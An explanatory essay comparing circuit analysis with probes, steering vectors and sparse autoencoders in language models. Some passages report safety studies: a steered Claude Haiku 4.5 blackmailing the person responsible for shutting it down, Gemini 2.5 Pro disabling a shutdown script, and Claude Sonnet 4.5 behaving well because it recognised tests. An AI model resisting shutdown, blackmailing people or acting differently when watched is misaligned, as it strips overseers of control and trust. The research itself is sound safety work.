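# Do circuit analysis and representation-level methods find the same features in language models?

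## Two ways of studying what happens inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Its developers write the training procedure but not the computation the network learns, which nobody can read directly from the network's billions of numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out that computation.

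Circuit analysis works from the bottom up, starting with the parts of the network and tracing which of them produce a given behaviour. It usually yields a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. Representation-level methods work from the top down, starting with a concept, such as honesty, and looking for how it is represented in the network's activity as a whole. They usually yield a direction, a vector that stands for the concept. Researchers describe both approaches as finding the model's features, meaning the units of what the model represents. If both describe the same network correctly, their findings should be consistent, but this is hard to check because a set of connections can't be compared directly with a vector.

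The labels come from *Representation Engineering* (2023) by Zou, Phan and colleagues, which borrowed a contrast from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues classed existing work on neurons and circuits as Sherringtonian and argued that it had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They offered representation engineering, which reads and changes concepts through directions in activations, as the missing Hopfieldian counterpart. They also cited the physicist P. W. Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", on why the parts of a complex system do not by themselves explain the whole. They further objected that finding a circuit took a great deal of manual work, much of which is now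 automated.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, used the same labels in their review of the field. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead distinguished between finding roles for a network's components and finding components for given roles. Usage still varies. Sharkey and colleagues call both approaches "mechanistic interpretability", while Zou and colleagues use that name only for the bottom-up approach.

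### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer carries a vector of d numbers, the residual stream. The width d runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for the token at that position. Each layer then adds to it twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from a block of neurons known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

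h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Components add to the vector without overwriting it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the sum of everything they have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much of the vector came from the embedding and how much from each component. The formulas omit a normalisation step before each part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats that step as little more than a change of scale for any fixed input.

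*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Each component takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another, and the stream itself does no processing. One could therefore rotate the stream, and all those matrices to match, without changing the model's behavior. This means the stream has no privileged basis. There is no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate, such as number 512, to mean anything, so researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead.

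The stream also receives output from far more neurons than it has dimensions. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 the ratio is a hundred to one.

An MLP block works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A neuron is one entry in the middle of this formula. Its row of W₁ gives the direction along which it measures h, and its column of W₂ is the vector it adds to the stream, in proportion to its activation. The function f acts on each neuron separately, typically by setting negative values to zero or close to it. The coordinates therefore do have a special status here, and neurons were the natural first candidates for features. Many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron activated by pictures of cats and by pictures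 of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has many of them, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently, and each works in a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that the work of a head splits into two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets which positions the head draws on. The position t that receives information produces a query, each position s that might supply it produces a key, and the dot product of the two, after rescaling, is an attention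 score. A softmax function turns the scores into weights A(t, s) that add up to 1. The OV circuit (for output and value) sets what the head copies from those positions. With V for the head's value matrix and O for its output matrix,

output at position t = Σₛ A(t, s) · O V h(s)

Elhage and colleagues often found errors in one-layer models that show how separate a head's QK and OV circuits are. For example, a head might raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and the score of "bay" after "keep … at". To do this, its QK circuit has to link both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit has to turn "keep" into a higher score for both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also raise the scores of the wrong pairings, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

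The split also makes a useful experiment possible. A researcher can save all the attention weights from one run and hold them fixed during another run in which something else has changed. Any effect that survives does not depend on where the heads look, because they are still drawing on the same positions as before. It must have travelled through the OV circuits, through the MLPs, or straight down the residual stream to the output. (The word "circuit" does double duty here. The QK and OV circuits are the two halves of a single head, while a circuit in the general sense usually takes in many heads and MLP blocks across many layers.)

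### From components up to a behaviour

Bottom-up work starts with a narrow behaviour. A common example is indirect object identification, where the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The researcher generates thousands of such sentences and chooses a metric m to measure success. This is most often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right token minus its raw score for a wrong one.

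Each sentence then gets a partner with a different right answer, for instance the same sentence with Mary doing the giving. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations. In activation patching, the model runs on the original sentence again, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the partner run:

effect = m(original run) − m(patched run)

If the effect is large, the component carries something the behaviour depends on. One could also set the component to zero or add noise. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, follows earlier research in preferring partner sentences, because the component then takes only values it would really have. The choice of partner sentence matters a great deal, though. If it swaps in a random third name, the experiment isolates how the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, which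 is a different task from producing "Mary" in the first place. Two teams using different partner sentences can therefore find different circuits for what sounds like the same behaviour.

The next step is to rank connections. Path patching replaces only what passes from one component to another and leaves the rest of the sender's output alone. This gives a finer picture at a steep price, since the connections are so many: Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, counted 195,865 of them in the later layers alone of Qwen 3 8B, a mid-sized open model. An algorithm named ACDC (for automatic circuit discovery) starts at the output and works backwards, tests each connection in turn, and drops those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching avoids the separate tests by using the gradient, which measures how fast m changes as the activation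 changes:

score of a connection ≈ gradient of m × (value in original run − value in partner run)

Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to score every connection in the model. The method needs so few passes because it treats the model as linear between the two runs. As a result, the scores can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together. A common refinement averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs; Cheng and colleagues use ten steps.

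Finally the researcher keeps the highest-scoring connections, discards the others, and checks what is left. The check is called faithfulness. Write m(M) for the score of the full model, m(∅) for the score with every component patched, and m(C) for the score when only the circuit C works normally and everything outside it has its patched value. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 3, the fully patched model −1 and the circuit 2. Faithfulness is then 3/4, meaning that the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against a behaviour and a circuit may leave them out. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues separate two aims that researchers had often conflated: finding the circuit that performs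 the task best and finding the one that behaves most like the model, including its faults.

A circuit's faithfulness generally rises with its size, and the whole model is trivially faithful to itself, so researchers usually look for the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeds some cut-off. Cheng and colleagues use 0.85, which is an arbitrary choice. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from a thousandth of the model's connections to all of them. Researchers can also patch the circuit itself and check whether the behaviour disappears. Circuits that are small, sufficient and necessary at once are rare. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour, and models often have spare routes to the same output.

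The induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models, is an example of a complete circuit analysis. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position that holds C also holds information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer matches its query against this information, attends to the position that holds C, and copies C to the output. The analysis identifies which component performs each step. For larger models and vaguer behaviours, researchers usually get only a list of important connections, with much less explanation of what each one does.

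### From a concept down to a direction

Top-down work rests on the linear representation hypothesis: the claim that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In its strong form it covers all concepts, so that one can write any activation as a weighted sum of feature directions,

h ≈ Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text at hand. In its weak form it covers only some of them. Researchers dispute how far either form holds, but the methods need only that it holds roughly for the concept in question.

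To find a direction for a concept, a researcher first collects contrasting texts. For honesty, these might be responses that a model gives when told to be honest and when told to lie. For a concept like happiness, Zou and colleagues show the model a passage and ask it to consider the amount of happiness in it. They report that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough. The researcher then chooses a layer and a token position, often the last one, and records the residual stream there for every text.

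There are several ways to get from two piles of vectors to one direction. The simplest is the mean difference:

v = mean of h over texts with the concept − mean of h over texts without it

Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions fit the labels. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis. They pair up the texts, take the differences between their activations, and find the axis along which these differences vary most. The methods can find different directions in the same data. A mean difference reflects everything that differs on average between the piles, even accidental differences in length or tone, whereas a probe puts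 its weight on whatever separates the piles best.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides what comes next into reading and control. Reading means taking the dot product h · v on a new text and treating the result as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. For control, one adds the vector back while the model is running, which makes it a steering vector:

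h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. One can also remove the concept by subtracting from h whatever part of it lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes steering methods that range from simple offsets to transformations of the whole activation, but most of the evidence in this area comes from plain addition and removal.

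Reading and control support different conclusions. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier layers and unused by later ones, or the probe may be detecting another property that correlates with the concept in the training texts. A flexible enough probe can even score well on noise. A standard check for this last problem is to train a second probe of the same kind on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. If adding v changes the output in the expected way, the direction has a causal influence on the output, but how that influence works remains open. The vector may act on several features at once, or produce its effect by a route that the model never takes without the intervention. Finding the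 route is a task for bottom-up methods.

### Sparse autoencoders, between the two camps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the activations of the model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder D turns the list back into an approximation of h:

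z = ReLU(Eh + b),  h ≈ Dz

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The squared term penalises bad reconstruction, and the other term penalises the total strength of the active entries, with λ setting the balance between the two. There is a loophole here, because the network could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the columns of D to make up for it. So the usual practice is to fix every column at length 1. A popular variant drops the penalty and just keeps the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150. The dictionary is several times wider than the stream. A stream of 2,304 dimensions and an expansion factor of 8 make 18,432 entries.

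Each entry, or dictionary feature, has a direction (its column of D) and an activation strength on every token. Features don't come with names, so a person or, often now, another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common.

SAEs have something in common with both approaches. They are bottom-up in that they learn without being told which concepts to look for, and researchers interpret the results afterward. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, contrast them with probes, which learn from labels. But SAE features are directions in the same space in which top-down researchers compute theirs. Researchers can therefore use a feature to read or steer the model's activations, or measure its angle to a mean difference. They can also build circuits with features as the components.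 The best-known method for this replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, then traces which features feed into which on a given prompt. Transcoders are related to SAEs, but they imitate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing a single activation.

This makes SAEs the obvious place to look for agreement between the two approaches, though they are not a neutral test. Their training objective assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, and an SAE will produce a dictionary whether or not the model works that way. The objective also rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so an SAE can easily miss a feature that matters a lot for behaviour but little for reconstruction.

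### What would count as the same feature

For two directions the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For a dictionary feature, one has to specify whether the vector is the row of E that detects the feature or the column of D that writes it, since the two need not be parallel. Most comparisons use the column.

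Cosines in high dimensions are easy to misread because two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. If both vectors have length 1, we can rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√d. Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B has a width of d = 2,304, so the chance level is 1/48, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.1 is about five times that level, even though it looks negligible.

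The 1/√d estimate is best treated as a floor, because it assumes that all directions are equally likely. Vectors in real models are not spread so evenly. Elhage and colleagues found token embeddings concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. If two vectors came from a region that effectively used only 100 dimensions, chance would produce cosines of about 0.1.

Circuits need a different measure. Cheng and colleagues define the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the size of the smaller one:

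overlap = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / min(|C₁|, |C₂|)

A small circuit that lies wholly inside a large one therefore scores 1, the maximum. If connections were drawn at random, the expected overlap would equal the larger circuit's share of the model's connections. An overlap of 0.9 is thus far above chance for circuits with a tenth of the connections, but is what chance alone would produce for circuits with nine tenths.

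Steering vectors can have circuits too, so the two kinds of finding can be compared. Researchers run the model on a single text with and without the vector, rather than on two different sentences, then patch between the two runs. The relevant connections carry the vector's effect from the layer where the vector is added through to the model's output.

High overlap does not guarantee that two circuits do the same job. They might share 95 of 100 connections but differ in one that everything else has to pass through. Cheng and colleagues therefore also test whether the circuit found for one method carries the effect of the other. They take the smallest faithful circuit for vector A, steer with vector B, hold every connection outside A's circuit at its unsteered value, and measure how much of B's effect remains. They use a random circuit twice the size as a control. If A's circuit preserves B's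 effect, the two vectors act through the same connections, but they do not necessarily carry the same content.

These measures can disagree. Cheng and colleagues used different methods to obtain steering vectors for the same behaviour at the same layer. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but their circuits were interchangeable. This can happen when a component responds to only part of a vector. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but a component that depends only on the first coordinate responds identically to both.

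## Four answers researchers give

Researchers disagree about whether circuit analysis and representation-level methods should find the same features, and some doubt that it matters. Their answers fall into four broad positions, and a researcher can consistently accept more than one. Few people defend these positions as answers to this exact question. Most of the arguments come from essays about what the field should study.

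### Both methods find features that are really there

The case for convergence starts from the formula for an MLP block. If we write it out one neuron at a time, it becomes

MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + b₂,  with aᵢ = f(rᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where rᵢ and wᵢ are neuron i's row of W₁ and column of W₂. Each term aᵢwᵢ has the same form as a steering vector αv, except that a researcher chooses α, while the text determines aᵢ. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". One can take the comparison a step further, because rᵢ · h + bᵢ is also what a probe computes before σ turns it into a probability. A neuron is then a small probe wired to a small steering vector, and the model already contains huge numbers of the objects that top-down researchers build for themselves.

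(In many current models a neuron multiplies two readings of h together. Its activation can then be strongly negative, in which case it adds −wᵢ. For this reason researchers often count a neuron's two signs, or poles, separately.)

The residual stream gives another reason to expect the methods to meet. Because the stream is a running sum, the mean difference for a concept is exactly

v = Σ꜀ (mean output of c with the concept − mean output of c without it)

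where c runs over the embedding and all the earlier heads and neurons. A top-down direction is already a sum of bottom-up contributions.

This is much help only if individual neurons are meaningful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that they are, though much of the field came to believe otherwise. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the 2020 article that presented the standard example of superposition, a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers that a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car from the combination of those neurons. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that gain related triggers during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not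 contain "iy". Anyone who looked only at the finished neuron would see two triggers that seem unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in one open model have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also found neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. If these findings are right, researchers who start from components and those who start from concepts are describing units that the network itself uses, and any lasting disagreement between them means that at least one group has made a mistake.

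The sum for v is weak evidence of convergence because it holds for every mean difference, even one that has nothing to do with the concept. To support convergence, a direction would have to get most of its weight from a manageable number of components whose meanings fit the concept, and there may be too many components for that. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons fell. So even if every neuron in a model were readable, the computation on a single token could still involve far too many neurons to read. This doesn't refute Cammarata, whose claim concerns individual neurons, and a narrow behaviour may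 well need far fewer neurons than general prediction does.

### They find related but different things

Some researchers take a more cautious position. They distinguish between features that can be read from a model's activations, features that change its behaviour when altered, and features the model uses to produce that behaviour without intervention. These three sets may overlap a good deal without being identical.

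A first-order approximation shows why. Let g be the gradient of a metric m with respect to the residual stream at some layer. For a small α,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α g · v

The layers after that point determine g, while the v that best separates two sets of activations depends on the layers before that point and on the texts the researcher picked. Training probably brings v and g closer together, since a model gains little from information that no later layer uses, but a good direction for reading is not guaranteed to lie close to g.

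The gap can appear even within a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" after a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and after a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Labeling the neuron by its input will therefore give a different feature from labeling it by its output, though both labels are accurate.

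Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a clearer case with dictionary features. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that looked nearly identical. Both were active on the same token, both were most active on text about the colour green, and both raised the scores of green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

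The same researchers then examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which would have looked reasonable to monitor. They used a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, but strengthening the others had no effect. The effective feature connected to later features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, whereas the others connected to features for merely discussing it.

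These results could also support convergence. The hex-code feature did steer the model when the question was about hex codes, so one could argue that reading and steering matched all along and that "green" was a bad label. The feature's downstream connections, which are bottom-up evidence, supplied a better one. Anthropic tested whether such connections help predict steering, using ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. A language model ranked the features in each group, with a score of 0 if it always put the right one first and about 0.5 if it guessed. Given only the texts on which each feature was most active, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output words that each feature favoured improved it to 0.355. Circuits therefore help to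 predict steering, but the result was still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the researchers ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### Convergence is the wrong test

Three groups would judge interpretability by something other than agreement between methods. They make quite different claims, though people often cite them together as evidence that researchers are moving away from circuit analysis.

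**Hendrycks and Hiscott** argue that researchers should study models at the level of representations rather than circuits. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. Their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) begins with complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Drivers often cannot explain why they chose one parking spot over another, because too many small influences affected the choice. Large models are comparably complex, so Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that the models reason in steps a person could follow.

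They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should have been possible to build a vastly smaller model. An explanation can be shortened by keeping only the main features, but this leaves out the edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

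Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The study took months to find the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. By contrast, Hendrycks and Hiscott write, representation engineering has already made models more honest and harder to attack. If they are right, we should expect useful directions to have no intelligible circuit behind them, and the lack of one doesn't count against a direction.

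The argument from size works best against the hope of explaining a whole model, whereas a circuit for indirect object identification is meant to explain only one task. A direction is also a drastic compression, and a few thousand numbers meant to represent honesty in every context will surely miss some edge cases. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post written in reply, asks why the two approaches can't both be useful. It cites Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one dictionary feature and the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. A commenter was less impressed by another Anthropic example, in which researchers traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To replace Texas with China, the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −2. The commenter objected that multiplying by zero should have been enough if the features had separated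 the concepts cleanly.

**Google DeepMind's interpretability team** judges methods by the problems they solve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team no longer tries to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't examine the model's internals. For instance, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning pointed to a conflict between instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need circuit analysis or representation-level methods.

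Their leading example, from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, does use a direction. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did not beat the plain steering vector, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions.

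Nanda and colleagues do not conclude from this that bottom-up work is misguided. They think SAEs are good at finding things nobody knew to look for, and they can't rule out that more ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with time and investment. (Hendrycks nevertheless commented under their post that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable".) Their impression is that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If so, one might expect top-down and bottom-up methods to agree on the legible part and disagree more in the tail.

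*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post critical of this programme, argues that once researchers score interpretability against simple black-box methods, the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it produced understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by accepting a successful prediction about the model as a proxy task. But their Sonnet example shows the difficulty. They acknowledge that the vector could in principle have carried concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have created the bad behaviour that it seemed to uncover. They don't think this happened, but the figure of 8 per cent is compatible with both explanations. Deciding between them requires finding out what the vector does inside the model, so agreement with bottom-up evidence still matters.

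**Anthropic's interpretability team** also changed its priorities, a year later. Its main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

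Lindsey's reasoning partly conflicts with DeepMind's. Nanda and colleagues had been pleasantly surprised by how much they could learn from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey worries that it is becoming less informative because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to look inside them. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey's team also investigates real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, where the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

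Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, Lindsey does not say that one level of description is the right one. That seems sensible, but a team that works at several levels will sometimes get conflicting answers and still have to resolve them. An investigation into why a model attacked a real system, for example, needs to find the cause, not just a direction that was active at the time.

### There may be no single feature to find

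The remaining position is that asking whether two methods find "the same feature" wrongly assumes that each behaviour has one correct description. If many descriptions fit equally well, two methods could disagree without either being wrong. They could also agree only because they share an assumption, such as that features are directions.

The approximation m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α g · v shows how easily this could happen. If we add to v any vector orthogonal to g, the effect on m stays the same to first order. In Gemma 2 2B, that vector can vary in 2,303 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, so an experiment with one prompt and one metric determines only one number about v. The steering vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared had low cosines but interchangeable circuits, as we would expect if vectors could differ this much and still have the same effect.

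Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trains a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt sees no reason to call this vector artificial and mean differences or dictionary features natural, since averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are also odd objects, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than those averages. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes counterexamples like this one, but allows that somebody may manage it.

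Bottom-up units have a similar problem. A commenter on *SAE vs. RepE* lists as a known fault of SAEs that they find different features when retrained from a different random start. Neurons are more stable because the model's weights fix them, but what a neuron means depends on where one draws a concept's boundaries. Cammarata admits that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by classifying neurons by their role in the computation, that is, by which earlier neurons drive them and how later ones use their output. They treat the similarity of the triggering texts as secondary.

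The best reply is that testing on more prompts rules out more of the candidates, because each prompt has its own gradient. A description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on thousands of varied prompts therefore has far fewer rivals than one fitted to a single prompt. (Even under this approximation, the gradients would have to span all 2,304 dimensions to leave only one candidate.) It may also be fair to give less weight to vectors that push activations where ordinary text never does. A natural feature might then be one that the model writes into the stream in normal use, which is true of neurons by construction. Hewitt grants that strange steering vectors do not rule out that some directions are truly linear.

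### The questions on which they part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that experiments can test. The most basic question is whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best changes it. If both methods find the model's real features, the two directions should match closely once the labels are good enough. Researchers who expect the methods to find related but different features predict gaps between the two directions that better labels will not close.

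Researchers can also break a steering vector down into contributions from the model's neurons and attention heads. This is always possible for a mean-difference vector, so they check whether a few neurons and heads account for most of the effect and whether their meanings fit the concept.

Another answer is to compare the methods directly, by applying both to the same behaviour in the same model and checking whether they find the same features. Hendrycks and Hiscott would not count failing this test against a direction, and Nanda and colleagues would want to know what they could do with either finding.

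The hardest question is whether a model's behaviour has only one good description. If quite different descriptions predict that behaviour equally well on new prompts, two methods can disagree without either being wrong, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

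## Whether the direction that detects a concept is the one that changes it

Representation engineering often reuses the direction that detects a concept as a steering vector. If one direction is best for detection and another for steering, top-down methods can give different directions for the same concept. Someone who wants to check a circuit against the direction for honesty, for example, then has to choose which one to use.

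### Information a model has but does not use

This worry predates most work on steering. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model relies on the information that a probe finds. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they used a linear probe to find the directions that held a property, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed. A model that relied on the property should do worse without it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the property matters for the task.

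*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma that distinguished realised gains and losses from those that existed only on paper. It still distinguished them on new kinds of prompts, but steering with it did not reliably change how much risk the model took. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that results varied by model. In two Llama models, the directions that could be used to identify a concept's parent category also influenced which words the models predicted. The parent category was often just as easy to identify in Qwen3 14B, but the directions had little influence on its predictions.

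An intervention can fail because the probe is poor, even if the model uses the information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions for capitulation, where a model abandons its answer, from three models. The probes had scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778, and even the weakest beat chance by a statistically significant margin. Removing the direction had no effect in the first two models, but in the third it reduced how often the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Weak probes may therefore explain some of the reported gaps between detecting a concept and steering it, though three models are too few to show how good a probe has to be.

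High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the concept itself either, because much of that accuracy may come from things that tend to appear alongside the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts in an image network. For a concept such as "horse", they collected pictures without horses that the probe had mistaken for pictures of horses, then trained a second probe to detect those pictures. The second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy at detecting the real concepts, even though none of their positive examples contained the concept. The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

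Better training data could fix some of these problems. But even a perfect probe for a concept the model uses will usually point in a different direction from the mean difference.

### Why a probe and a mean difference diverge

As before, let v be the mean difference between activations with and without the concept. Activations also vary within each of the two classes, for reasons such as topic or style. The within-class covariance matrix Σ records how much they vary along each coordinate and which coordinates vary together. A probe with weights w gives each text the score w · h. The average scores of the two classes then differ by w · v, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the w that makes the gap between the classes as large as possible relative to the spread within them:

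J(w) = (w · v)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

Σw = (wᵀΣw / w · v) v

The fraction in brackets is just a number, and the length of w has no effect on J, so the best direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹v

The probe starts from the mean difference and gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If they varied equally in every direction, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the probe would point in the same direction as the mean difference.

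Suppose two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances 1 and 9, and the mean difference between classes is (1, 1). The best probe is then proportional to (1, 1/9). Both coordinates shift by the same amount when the concept appears, but the probe gives the second one ninth of the weight because it is noisier. The cosine between the probe and the mean difference is 0.78.

A common measure of detection is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same variance in both classes,

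AUROC = Φ(w · v / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor of 2 appears because the formula compares two noisy scores. Along the mean difference, the gap is 2 and the variance is 10, which gives an AUROC of about 0.67. Along the probe, the gap and the variance are both 10/9, which gives about 0.77.

The probe can even give weight to a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0), and both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best probe is then proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same average with and without the concept, but it shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise and raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. As a steering vector, however, this probe would also lower the second coordinate, even though that coordinate is unrelated to the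 concept.

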